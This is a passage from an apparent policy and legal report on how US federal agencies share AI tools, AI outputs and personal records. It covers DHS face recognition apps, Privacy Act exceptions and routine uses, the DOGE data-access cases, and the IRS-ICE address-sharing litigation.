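Since 2002, a federal statute has let state and local governments buy information technology from GSA's schedule, an arrangement known as cooperative purchasing. Under GSA's standard terms, each purchase is a separate contract between the vendor and the buyer. The contract includes most of the schedule's terms, but the federal government isn't a party to it or liable under it. A city that buys this way therefore accepts new terms, which may include GSA's AI clause.

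The AI companies made little use of this route at first. In May 2026, GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026) still marked Claude and Gemini "Federal Agencies Only". In September, OpenAI extended its new federal price to every state, local and tribal government, and by late November GSA's list showed the Claude discount open to them as well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, and the new deal makes about 23 million eligible.

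The city police in the machine shop case could therefore license a model themselves. If they chose Claude, they would have to accept Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent. The written terms would restrict them more if they licensed Claude than if they received a report that the Defense Department had made with it.

OpenAI's offer also limits access according to what a tool can do. Every verified government body gets approval for Daybreak Blue, a service for defending computer networks. Daybreak Red supports the riskier work of finding flaws and confirming that an attacker could exploit them. It requires a separate request, so OpenAI can decide case by case who gets it.

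Federal agencies can also give local governments money to buy technology. Operation Stonegarden, a Homeland Security grant program, pays for overtime and equipment for state, local and tribal police who work with the Border Patrol. Some departments have spent the money on cameras that read license plates. Congress added $450 million to the program in its main tax and spending law of 2025. The police department signs its own contract with the vendor, so it must accept new terms as well as the conditions of the grant.

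A grant can let a federal agency get around a limit in its own contract, even unintentionally. Suppose a camera company refuses to sell to the Border Patrol but sells to police. The Border Patrol could give a sheriff a grant to buy the cameras and then ask the sheriff to run searches for it. It would get the information it wanted without the company breaking its promise about whom it sells to.

### Mobile Fortify, from the airport gate to the traffic stop

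Homeland Security has changed the users and purpose of one AI tool several times, and its inventories and privacy documents record much of this history. CBP runs the Traveler Verification Service, a face recognition system used mainly to confirm the identity of people crossing the border. At an airport gate, the system typically compares a passenger's face with photos of the people booked on that flight. Homeland Security first confirmed in January 2026 that the technology comes from the Japanese company NEC (Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*).

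On May 20, 2025, ICE began using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers use CBP's matching systems on their phones. When an officer points the phone at someone in the street, the app shows the person's name, date of birth and alien number, and whether the government has ordered them deported, according to 404 Media's *DHS Gives Local Cops a Facial Recognition App To Find Immigrants*. It can also take fingerprints without contact and read identity documents. 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) reports that, according to attendees, an ICE official told a conference that officers had used the app more than 200,000 times.

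The change of setting makes face matching much harder. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. Comparing a passenger with 300 people booked on a flight then carries about a 0.03% chance of a false match, while comparing a face with 250 million records will produce about 250 false matches. An operator can require a closer resemblance, but the software will then miss more correct matches. Light and camera angle are also worse on a street than at a gate. 404 Media reports that Mobile Fortify has made mistakes and that officers have used it on American citizens.

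ICE got all this without a contract with NEC. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the public list of the department's AI systems, states that CBP "owns and operates these models" and that the app simply displays the results to ICE. NEC is CBP's vendor, and ICE "does not contract directly" with it, so ICE accepted no terms from NEC. At most, ICE inherited the terms NEC had agreed with CBP, and since CBP still runs the software, CBP could argue that every search is its own. A contract that licensed the system to CBP alone might not have prevented this. It would also have needed to restrict whose questions CBP could answer, or for what purpose.

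ICE was using the app on people in the street before either ICE or CBP had finished checking whether it was safe, according to their own entries in the inventory's 2025 edition. ICE marked the app as high-impact and already deployed, with an authority to operate, which meant it had passed its security check. But ICE listed the testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeal process as in progress. It also wrote that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the models, and referred readers to CBP's entry, which FedScoop found was also unfinished.

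Homeland Security starts its privacy review with a short form, called a privacy threshold analysis, to determine whether a new system needs a full privacy impact assessment. The form for Mobile Fortify showed that the app needed one. But ICE had not carried out an assessment specifically for it, according to a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group.

OMB told agencies to stop using any high-impact AI that didn't meet its minimum requirements by April 3, 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department updated its inventory in July and generally filled in the missing sections. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening with these systems between April and July. An agency can also reduce its obligations by reclassifying a tool. In the July update, ICE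 moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a system from the minimum requirements, and deleted the section on its safeguards.

### The version for local police

CBP has also built a version for local officers, called Mobile Identify. It is for officers in a federal program known as 287(g), which lets state and local police carry out some immigration duties under ICE's direction. Under the program's Task Force Model, they can do so during ordinary police work, such as a traffic stop. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that the app appeared in Google's app store on October 30, 2025. It disappeared soon afterward.

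In June 2026, reporters found a threshold analysis for an app with the same function, the ICE Task Force Module. It is unclear how the two apps are related or how many local officers have used either. The analysis lists a launch date of September 24, 2025, but describes the project as still in development, and Homeland Security declined to give NPR more detail (Michigan Public, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026).

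The local version returns much less information than ICE's own app. It compares a face with more than 250 million Homeland Security and visa records, then displays an instruction either not to detain the person under ICE's authority or to contact ICE with a reference code. It doesn't show the officer the person's name or immigration history. This sensible restriction probably limits how much federal data ends up in police files, but an officer who receives a reference code may still treat the person as a suspect before anyone at ICE has checked the match.

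The purpose also changed again. ICE officers are supposed to be looking for people they can deport, but a deputy at a traffic stop meets whoever is driving. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project asked whether officers need any suspicion before they scan someone, or whether they can "walk around taking photos of whoever". The form gives no clear answer, though it states that officers won't know a person's citizenship beforehand and may photograph US citizens. Homeland Security says that its methods are constitutional and that it wants its local partners to have the tools they need.

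ICE's privacy office approved the form on September 25, 2025. It concluded that existing assessments of CBP's systems were enough for now, and that the approval would last three years unless the app's collection or use of personal information changed (Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*). *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* (Ramm, 2026) uses counts from ICE's website to show the program's growth between the day of the approval and December 1, 2026. Some of the recent growth came from Texas, where a new state law requires sheriffs who run jails to join some form of 287(g). The number of agencies whose officers could qualify for the app has almost quadrupled, but the terms of the approval did not require ICE to conduct a new review because of that growth.

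Local officers don't appear to accept any terms from NEC. Their departments sign an agreement with ICE, which puts the officers under ICE's supervision while they do immigration work. ICE cites 287(g) as the legal basis for giving them the app, so it can treat sheriff's deputies as if they were its own officers. A license that allowed "ICE" to use a tool could be read to cover thousands of local officers, unless it limited use to ICE's own employees.

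The photos and the officer's location go to CBP, which keeps each photo for 15 years whether or not the face matched anyone. CBP stores them in its Automated Targeting System, a federal database for screening travelers and cargo. CBP's public notice for that database governs the record at first, but if ICE takes enforcement action, ICE's own notice applies instead. If a deputy scans a citizen by mistake, the photo can therefore stay in the database until the 2040s even if the citizen is not arrested.

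## When may federal records and AI outputs pass from one agency to another?

An agency without access to another agency's AI tool may still want the personal records fed into it or the reports it produced. Whether it can get them depends largely on the Privacy Act of 1974, which bans disclosure without consent except in cases it lists.

### The ban and its exceptions

The ban applies only to a record in a system of records. Counsel Stack's *Records maintained on individuals* reproduces the current statute, which defines a record as any item of information about an individual that an agency maintains and that includes a name, number, photograph or other identifier. A system of records is a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by one of those identifiers. The statute defines an individual as a US citizen or permanent resident, so it protects the owner of the machine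 shop but generally not a tourist or a foreign student. However, a 2016 law lets citizens of some countries sue over certain disclosures.

The statute now lists 13 exceptions to the ban. Stuessy counted 12 in 2023, which was correct then. Congress added another in October 2024 through the *Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act* (2024), so that the office that estimates the cost of legislation could get agencies' data. Several exceptions have narrow purposes, such as the census, court orders and health emergencies. These three matter most for sharing between agencies:

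| | Need-to-know | Routine use | Law enforcement request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may receive the record | Employees of the agency that holds it | Outsiders whom the agency's published notice describes | Federal, state and local bodies that enforce the law |
| Main condition | The employee needs it for official duties | The purpose is compatible with the reason for collecting the record | The head of the requesting body asks in writing for specific records |
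| Advance public notice | None | Yes | None |
| Log of disclosures | None | Yes | Yes, but the person has no right to see it |

The need-to-know exception is broader than its name suggests. *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026), a guide for people who work with government data, points out that the duties of the employee who needs the record don't have to be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected it. This is why the exception could cover the TSA's sharing of passenger names with ICE.

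A law enforcement request must identify the records wanted and the investigation or other activity they are needed for. This works well when the police already have a suspect and know who holds the file. The city police could ask the Defense Department for its report on the machine shop, but only if they knew or guessed that it existed. An agency that wants to volunteer information to the police usually relies on a routine use instead.

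Law enforcement and intelligence agencies can exempt some of their systems from parts of the Act, such as the duty to show people their own files, but not from the ban on disclosure.

### How an agency makes a routine use

A routine use is a category of outside disclosure that an agency defines for itself, whether or not the disclosure is part of an office's daily routine. This is why Barnes and Bernstein call it a "policy escape valve".

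The agency drafts a description of who will receive the records and for what purpose. It reports the proposal to OMB and to the responsible committees in both houses of Congress, and publishes it in the database's system of records notice. The public then has 30 days to comment. The agency must consider the comments, but it doesn't have to answer them or explain why it rejected them. After the 30 days, it may begin disclosing records. It must still decide whether each disclosure is compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected, and it may always refuse.

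Agencies must also list their routine uses on the forms they use to collect information. In *Covert v. Harrington* (1989), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Energy Department could not rely on a routine use that it had left off the form its employees filled in. But an agency that adds a routine use later need not contact the people whose records it already holds, so they may have to read the Federal Register to learn that a new agency can receive their information.

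None of these steps lets anyone outside the executive branch block the change. OMB answers to the same president as the agency, and a congressional committee that objects would need new legislation to stop it. The procedure does require an agency to describe its plans publicly, which the need-to-know exception does not. But the main limit on a routine use is that it must be "compatible" with the purpose for which the record was collected.

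### What counts as compatible

Congress did not define "compatible". Barnes and Bernstein sort the disclosures that agencies treat as compatible into three groups. Some are essential to the program that collected the data, as when an agency sends employee records to a payroll contractor. Others protect the program's integrity, as when Medicare sends records to the Justice Department to prosecute fraud. A later statute requires the rest, and agencies treat Congress's decision as a substitute for compatibility.

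Courts have disagreed about how close the two purposes must be. The leading strict decision is *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), from the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Britt was a Marine Corps reservist whose civilian job was at the Immigration and Naturalization Service. Navy investigators looking into a possible crime sent their preliminary file to the immigration service because they thought it might bear on Britt's integrity as an employee. The court held that this violated the Act. It required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of gathering the information and the purpose of disclosing it, and found too little between a criminal inquiry and a review of someone's fitness for a job. The Navy's published notice did not make the disclosure lawful, because the Act requires both notice and compatible purposes.

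The Ninth Circuit took a similar view the same year in *Swenson v. US Postal Service*. A mail carrier had complained to members of Congress about how the Postal Service counted rural mail routes, and the Postal Service replied with information about the carrier's discrimination complaints. The court did not accept that this disclosure was compatible with the reason for keeping those records.

The D.C. Circuit read "compatible" more loosely in *US Postal Service v. National Association of Letter Carriers* (1993), a dispute over information about postal workers that their union wanted. It reasoned that in ordinary English a disclosure is compatible if it would not "actually frustrate" the purposes for which the agency gathered the information. A later court could confine the case to labor relations. Applied generally, though, the test would allow many disclosures, because sending a record to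 another agency seldom frustrates the purpose of collecting it. The exception is when people stop giving honest answers because they fear where the answers will go.

The difference would matter to the owner of the machine shop. The Defense Department's and Homeland Security's purposes probably converge enough even under *Britt*, since both concern the same smuggling. But if the Defense Department had sent the report straight to city police who wanted to know whatever they could about a local resident, the disclosure would probably fail *Britt*. It might well pass the D.C. Circuit's test, since police surveillance of one American would not frustrate the study of a foreign company.

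The Act lets people sue where they live, where the agency keeps the records or in the District of Columbia. An owner in Philadelphia could choose a court bound by *Britt*. Because the agency has to decide whether to share before it knows where anyone will sue, a cautious lawyer would plan for the stricter test, although an agency that wants to share quickly could cite respectable authority for the looser one.

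### Matching agreements

In 1988 Congress added rules to the Privacy Act for agencies that compare large sets of records by computer. It was mainly concerned that people who depended on federal benefits could lose a pension or disability payment because of a false match.

Before an agency discloses records for a covered match, it must sign a written matching agreement with the agency that will receive them. The agreement states the purpose, the legal authority, the records involved and the expected results, including any savings. It also sets rules for securing the records and destroying them afterward. A board of senior officials at each agency must approve it. The agencies send copies to Congress and make them available to the public. The agreement lasts up to 18 months and can be extended for one year. If the match suggests that someone is ineligible, the agency generally has to check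 the result independently and give the person a chance to contest it before cutting off payments.

Matching agreements also bar the receiving agency from copying the records or passing them on (redisclosure), even within its own organization, unless the law requires it or the match cannot work without it. This rule is stricter than the need-to-know exception, and comes much closer than a typical AI contract to a limit that still applies after data is shared.

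Few matches outside the benefits system need an agreement. The rules cover comparisons that check eligibility for federal benefits or recover money owed under benefit programs, and certain comparisons of federal personnel and payroll records. They do not cover a search for people to arrest or deport. If an AI system compares housing subsidy rolls with another agency's wage records to find tenants who earn too much, the agencies need a matching agreement. They probably don't need one to compare the same files to find tenants who are in the country unlawfully, for reasons unrelated to their subsidies, but they still need an exception to the ban on disclosure.

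Congress exempted other comparisons too. An agency may generally match its own systems against each other without an agreement, unless it is looking for grounds to punish federal employees. A criminal enforcement agency may run matches to gather evidence once it has opened an investigation of a named person. Congress also exempted statistical work, security clearance checks and foreign counterintelligence. In 2010 it added an exemption for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to look for fraud, waste and abuse, and in 2016 it exempted inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, from the matching rules.

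Each exemption has a good reason. For example, a detective with a named suspect shouldn't have to wait for a board to meet. But because the rules depend on the purpose of a comparison, they don't protect against many of the uses of AI that worry people most.

### Need-to-know and the DOGE cases

The need-to-know exception has two conditions, employment by the agency and an official need for the record. Both came into dispute in 2025, after President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative led by Elon Musk to modernize software and later to cut spending. An executive order of January 20, 2025 required each agency head to set up a DOGE team of at least four employees and to give DOGE's central office, the US DOGE Service, "full and prompt access" to unclassified records, as far as the law allowed.

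Unions sued HHS and the Department of Labor. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* of March 31, 2026, that ten people affiliated with DOGE received access to 19 sensitive systems at HHS, and three received access to eight at the Department of Labor. The systems held Medicare patients' diagnoses, the bank details of people who had claimed unemployment insurance, and photographs of migrant children who had arrived without their parents.

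Many of these people worked for several agencies at once, and one held eight appointments. The government argued that the paperwork settled whom they worked for, because each agency had either hired its DOGE team members or accepted them on loan (a "detail") from another agency. Bates disagreed, because a 2005 D.C. Circuit decision requires courts to look at the practical relationship, including what work the person does, where, and under whose supervision. He found it implausible that one worker could "faithfully serve so many independent loci of control". Some of the detail agreements also listed the DOGE Service's own access to the agency's systems as a reason for the loan. But Bates thought the structure the government described would probably be lawful if DOGE affiliates really worked for an agency and reported to its leaders while on its projects.

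The evidence that DOGE staff needed the records was also weak. The Department of Labor's chief information officer testified that the department did not ask them the usual questions about why they wanted access, and HHS did not review their needs individually. Both departments said the executive orders had made the need obvious. But HHS attributed access it granted on January 29 to an order to look for waste, fraud and abuse, and the government identified no such order issued before February 26. The February 26 order concerned discretionary contracts and grants, which does not explain why HHS opened Medicare patients' records to DOGE in early March.

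Bates still declined to rule for either side on the main claims, leaving open whether either department had broken the Privacy Act. The departments might yet show that DOGE staff had needed the systems for software modernization, a task in the original order, although Bates wrote that "the most likely explanation is that none of that happened". Bates also lacked full information about how many agencies each person had worked for, so the accompanying *Order* (2026) required HHS to supply the missing employment details. It also gave the parties until April 21 to propose how the case should continue. The unions lost a separate claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority, because they had not identified a specific statute it had clearly violated.

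A court in New York reached a firmer conclusion about the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal workers, retirees and job applicants. On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had violated both the ban on disclosure and the duty to keep records secure when it gave DOGE agents broad access in early 2025. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, reports that Cote found no evidence in the record that a modernization agenda had prompted the access. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs. Rogelberg (2026), in *Judge*, reports Cote's remark that government lawyers "barely defend" what OPM did.

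The government had argued that the people who received access were OPM employees. In its July brief, it said that no DOGE agent still had access and that OPM had found no sign anyone had extracted the plaintiffs' data, according to the Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). Judge Cote had not decided on a remedy by late October. The plaintiffs still want the court to order the deletion of any copies DOGE agents hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

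The ruling shows that the need-to-know exception has limits, but it came about 20 months after the unions sued. Cote had blocked DOGE's access in June 2025, but plaintiffs elsewhere have found it harder to get even temporary protection. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled for the government in a case about the Treasury's payment system because the plaintiffs had not identified a "final agency action", which they needed to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026)). They had to rely on that law because the Privacy Act doesn't expressly let people ask a court to stop an unlawful disclosure in advance.

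The full Fourth Circuit accepted in April 2026 that people suffer a real injury when an agency shows their data to someone who has no authority to see it. Its opinion in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), a case about Social Security records, compares DOGE to a janitor in a psychiatrist's office who reads a patient's private journal. The patient willingly gave the journal to the psychiatrist, but it still matters "who in the office" reads it. By the same reasoning, it matters which part of the government holds a record.

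The court nevertheless lifted an order against DOGE's access, which the Supreme Court had already suspended. Four of the judges who voted to lift it gave most weight to the Supreme Court's action. Judge Toby Heytens, in a part of the lead opinion that only two colleagues joined, reasoned that the plaintiffs might later win damages or an order to destroy data that DOGE had obtained unlawfully. Destroying the data would require finding every copy. After the court heard argument, the government admitted that DOGE had shared Social Security data through an unauthorized outside server, and that team members may have agreed to give data to a political group that wanted to overturn election results. Heytens called the admissions "alarming", but the court had to decide the appeal on the earlier evidence.

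Damages under the Privacy Act are hard to recover because a person must usually show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and that the violation cost them money. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Transportation Department and the Social Security Administration had compared their files on pilots and exposed one pilot's HIV status. A trial court found that the agencies had violated the Act, but the Supreme Court held that the pilot could not recover damages for mental distress alone.

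The DOGE cases are relevant to AI licenses because detailing an employee to another agency is an easy way to give that employee access to the other agency's models and records. Homeland Security could lend an analyst to the Defense Department, where the analyst might use the licensed model and read the machine shop report as a Defense employee. Bates's reasoning suggests that the Privacy Act would allow this only if the analyst really worked for the Defense Department during the loan. Taking the report back to Homeland Security afterward would be a new disclosure and would need its own exception.

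### When is an AI output a record?

These exceptions matter only if the Act covers the information. The Act defines a record without regard to whether a person or a machine wrote it. But the leading cases on what counts as a record, or as a system of records, predate modern AI, so courts would have to extend them to unfamiliar facts.

The rules are clearest for a report that an agency files under a person's name. If an AI model writes a summary about the machine shop's owner and analysts look it up by the owner's name, the summary is a record in a system of records, just as if an analyst had written it. The agency needs the owner's consent or an exception to send it elsewhere.

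The answer may change if the analyst files the same report under the foreign company's name. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that being able to retrieve information by a person's name is not enough and that the agency "must in fact retrieve records in this way", as quoted in ACUS's *Privacy Act Overview* (2025), a guide from a federal advisory body on how agencies work. If nobody looks up the report by the owner's name, the Act's ban may not apply, however much the report reveals about the owner. But the court suggested that a few such searches might be enough when an agency gathers information to investigate people. A judge might also have to decide whether a report on a company is "about" an American supplier named in it, since the D.C. Circuit has held that naming someone in a file isn't always enough to make the file about them.

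AI makes *Henke* harder to apply. The court could draw its line in 1996 because agencies organized and searched their files in particular ways. An analyst can now ask an AI assistant what the department knows about someone, and the assistant can search millions of documents never indexed by name. If analysts do this regularly, the agency arguably retrieves information by name from the whole archive, which would make the archive a system of records and require a public notice. An agency could reply that the assistant searches by meaning and that names are only one part of the query. The first argument seems better when the query is little more than a name, but *Henke* doesn't settle the question.

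The Privacy Act is harder to apply to a score that software computes on demand and never stores. Suppose an officer enters a traveler's name, and the software reads the person's travel and payment history, displays a risk score of 72 and deletes it. The score is information about an individual, and the agency arguably maintains it, because the Act defines "maintain" to include using and disseminating information. But a system of records is a group of records from which the agency retrieves information, and here the software creates a new score each time, so there is no group of old scores to retrieve from.

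The software did retrieve the travel and payment histories by name. If they come from a system of records, telling another agency the score may disclose something from them. *Using AI to Improve the Government—Without Violating the Privacy Act* (Frazier, 2025) quotes a rule against disclosing without consent "any information that has been retrieved from a protected record". An agency could not avoid that rule by paraphrasing a file over the telephone. A bare number less clearly discloses the file, since nobody could work out from a 72 where the person had traveled or what they had bought. But the receiving agency wants the number because it condenses the file, and it may search or detain someone based on it. A court that cared about the Act's purpose would probably treat the score as covered, while one that read the definitions narrowly might not.

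If the score isn't a record, the person has no right under the Act to see or correct it, and the agency doesn't have to log sending it. Once an officer at the other agency writes it in the person's file, it becomes a record there, subject to that agency's notice and routine uses.

When an agency tunes a model on personal records, the first disclosure may occur before the model produces anything. Writing about reports that DOGE staff had fed Department of Education data into an AI system, Frazier argues that entering personal data into an outside company's system probably counts as disclosure, because the company gains access to the data. Frazier considers it a closer question if the model runs on the government's own computers. Agencies have long let contractors store and process records, often under a routine use written for that purpose, so an agency could usually make such a transfer lawful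 if it first prepared a notice describing that use.

It is much less certain whether the tuned model itself contains records. Tuning adjusts the model's weights, which have no separate row for each person, so an agency could reasonably say that it holds only numbers and no names. However, models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and a user who types a person's name may get back details from that person's file. If staff use the model that way, it works much like a database that they search by name. If they use it only to sort incoming mail, *Henke* weighs against treating it as such a database, even though the same details may be recoverable.

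An agency that gives another agency a tuned model, as OMB's 2025 memorandum often requires, might be disclosing every record used to tune it, only the records that someone can extract, or none. The Privacy Act's definitions don't clearly favor any of these answers. Until courts settle the matter, an agency would be wise to test whether a tuned model reveals personal details, and to find an exception that covers the underlying records, before sharing the model.

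Courts may also have to decide what happens to a model trained on unlawfully disclosed data. In the Social Security case, Heytens wrote that if the plaintiffs won, the trial judge could order DOGE employees to destroy unlawfully obtained data "or work derived from such data". Only three of the court's judges endorsed that passage, so it doesn't bind later courts. A model tuned on the data could count as derived work. Deleting every copy of the model would comply with such an order, but removing one person's information from a model an agency wants to keep is technically much harder.

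## What does the record on routine uses show?

Congress expected agencies to use the routine use exception modestly. The exception came from the House version of the Privacy Act. When the House and Senate merged their bills in 1974, they described ordinary housekeeping as the model for it, such as an agency sending the Treasury the names it needs to issue paychecks. The drafters also wanted to discourage agencies from passing records to officials who might not understand why someone else had collected them. But Congress let each agency write its own routine uses, and complaints about how they did it began almost at once.

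### Early criticism

In the same Act, Congress set up the temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission to study record-keeping. Its staff read agency reports, held workshops and conducted hundreds of interviews. In *The Relationship Between Citizen and Government* (1977), the commission judged agencies' compliance "neither deplorable nor exemplary". It objected less to the law's flexibility than to agencies that had used that flexibility to "contravene its spirit".

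Some public notices covered so many kinds of records that readers learned very little from them. Agencies also left out how they used records internally, which often mattered more than what they sent elsewhere. The commission didn't think an agency should decide alone whether a particular transfer to another agency was desirable, so it wanted an independent body to judge. Congress never gave an independent body that power. The commission also found that officials had overestimated the burden of the Act. OMB had predicted costs of $200 million to $300 million a year, but the first year's operations cost less than $37 million.

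In 1977, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began comparing welfare rolls with federal payroll files to find employees who were drawing benefits improperly. The Civil Service Commission's top lawyer objected that nobody had any evidence against the employees before the comparison. The commission supplied the files anyway, and the government treated the disclosure as a routine use. Congress did not write separate rules for such comparisons until 1988.

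Later reviewers made similar complaints. In 1983 a House committee criticized OMB for losing interest in supervising the Act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed 25 agencies for a 2003 report and found uneven compliance. It estimated compliance at about 71% for the duty to check a record's accuracy before sending it outside the federal government. In 2008 GAO warned that the law did not require agencies to be very precise about why they held personal information, which could allow an unnecessarily broad range of uses.

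The privacy group EPIC (2025) goes further, arguing that agencies have often misused routine uses to get around the ban on disclosure. It cites OMB's 1975 guidelines, which required a routine use to relate to the purpose for which the agency kept the record. EPIC campaigns for a stricter law, but GAO and the 1977 commission, which were not campaigning for one, also found the limits on purpose too loose. None of them established how often a broadly worded notice led to a disclosure that a court would have rejected.

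### The orders of March 2025

On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243 to eliminate "information silos", in which one part of government keeps data from another. It required agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records for work on waste, fraud and abuse, and to authorize sharing both within and between agencies. They had 30 days to remove guidance that hindered this access or sharing, and were also required to review their system of records notices. The order also called for "unfettered access to comprehensive data" from state programs that receive federal money.

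The order applied only as far as the law allowed, so it could not repeal the Privacy Act. But it could change how agencies used the wide discretion the Act gives them over routine uses. An agency that had refused to share a database because it thought the purposes were too different now had to defend that view to the White House.

A second, more specific order, signed five days later, required agencies to add, where applicable, a routine use letting them send records to the Treasury to identify, prevent or recover improper payments. In August 2025 OMB issued a memorandum with the exact wording for the routine use.

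### Opening records to Do Not Pay

Do Not Pay is a Treasury service that helps agencies check whether someone should receive a payment, for example by showing that a beneficiary has died or that the government has barred a contractor. Congress has supported the service in legislation, and few people would object to its basic purpose.

The CIA's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records and Routine Uses* (2026), a notice published in the Federal Register on January 15, shows how widely an agency can apply OMB's wording. The CIA added that wording to a list of general routine uses that covers 41 systems of records. One system holds financial records, but others hold parking records, polygraph records, and the psychiatric records of employees and job applicants.

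The CIA may use the new provision only when a record is relevant to someone's eligibility for a payment or award. A polygraph chart seems unlikely to be, so the Treasury probably won't receive thousands of them. But the CIA could have listed only the systems it expected to draw on. Because it included all of its systems, the public can't tell what it plans to send.

The same list includes a much stricter routine use for intelligence disclosures that other provisions don't cover. Senior officials must approve each disclosure, weigh its benefits against its risks in writing, and assess whether the recipient will face further restrictions on using or sharing the record. The CIA did not add similar conditions to the Treasury provision.

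The Environmental Protection Agency took a narrower approach. *EPA Tweaks Privacy Act Records for Better Info Sharing* (2026), a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, reports that the agency's Federal Register notice of March 26, 2026 opens one system, which holds contract and vendor records. An agency collects a vendor's details partly to pay the vendor correctly, so using them to check payments would probably pass even the strict compatibility test in *Britt*. The CIA would find it much harder to show that it collected psychiatric records for a purpose that converges with checking payments.

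Other agencies published similar notices. The Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) added the wording to 12 systems in April. DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) added it to the department's "eligible" systems, and PRIA's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* describes a Defense Department notice that covers its own list of systems.

These notices show a weakness in the review process. Agencies must report new routine uses to OMB, but here OMB had written the text and told them to adopt it, so it was unlikely to object. It had done something similar in 2017, when it required every agency to add two routine uses for responding to data breaches. Standard wording does save work, and it can be better than what a small agency would draft itself.

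In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury gave notice of a system, separate from Do Not Pay, for tips from the public about fraud and misuse of federal funds. The Treasury can refer these tips to law enforcement, so it now has a role in deciding which investigators should hear about suspected fraud.

### Four transfers of personal data

The Do Not Pay notices mostly describe disclosures that agencies may make in the future. Four other disputes concern transfers that agencies made or demanded:

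| Records | Original purpose | New purpose | Main legal basis claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax addresses | Collecting taxes | Investigating immigration crimes | An exception in the tax code |
| Medicaid data | Providing health coverage | Finding people to deport | Statutes giving Homeland Security access to other agencies' information |
| Social Security data | Assigning numbers and tracking earnings | Checking citizenship, including that of voters | Routine uses and laws on verifying immigration status |
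| Food-assistance data | Deciding who receives benefits | Looking for fraud across states | The agriculture department's power to inspect state records |

The government relied mainly on routine uses for the Social Security data and on more specific laws for the other data, although the agriculture department also needed routine uses to share what it collected.

### Tax addresses and immigration enforcement

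Tax records have stronger protection than almost any other government records. Congress tightened the rules in 1976, after the Watergate investigations revealed that the Nixon White House had tried to use tax files against its opponents. Section 6103 of the tax code requires the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to keep tax returns and related information confidential unless the tax code allows a disclosure. Unlike an agency acting under the Privacy Act, the IRS cannot add an exception by publishing a notice. The 1977 commission supported extra protection because people must give the IRS information under threat of criminal punishment.

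One exception covers investigations of non-tax crimes. An agency can obtain certain information without a court order, but it must send a written request with the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS may disclose the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding, and they may use it only for that purpose. ICE was itself seeking addresses, so the requirement to supply one makes more sense as a check that both agencies mean the same person.

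The IRS and ICE signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, and ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that the IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, under 4% of those requested. For about 90% of these, the IRS had matched a name and taxpayer number but had not compared ICE's address with its own. Its procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field as a stand-in for a ZIP code. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly observed that an entry such as "Don't Care 12345" would have been enough, Courthouse News reports.

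In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of ICE's entries had lacked a street name or number, or had read "Unknown Address". It estimated that this affected less than 5% of the people whose addresses it had disclosed, or fewer than about 2,400. That figure measures incomplete requests, so it doesn't show how many times, if any, ICE received the wrong person's address.

Courts treated the agreement and the IRS's procedure differently. In February 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel declined to block the agreement, in an opinion by Senior Judge Edwards (2026). The panel read the tax code to allow disclosing addresses if the agency met all the conditions. It rejected an argument that Congress had never meant investigators to obtain addresses alone or in bulk, finding no such limit in the text.

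In *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), Judge Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the IRS had abandoned a policy of strict confidentiality without acknowledging or explaining the change, and had broken the tax code's conditions. The government said that one ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. It argued that someone could be personally engaged in an investigation that "starts with a high-level view of agency data". Kollar-Kotelly held that the statute did not cover an employee who merely passed the information to others.

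A different D.C. Circuit panel upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order on September 8, 2026. At the hearing, a government lawyer agreed that the sharing had not complied with section 6103 but called it an error rather than the policy. Judge Patricia Millett answered that an IRS official's sworn statement was "documentation of the very policy", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*. Judge Cornelia Pillard criticized the procedure because it "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", as quoted in Raymond (2026), *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The IRS had used fairly simple matching, but the same criticism would apply to an AI system that approved requests without checking each condition.

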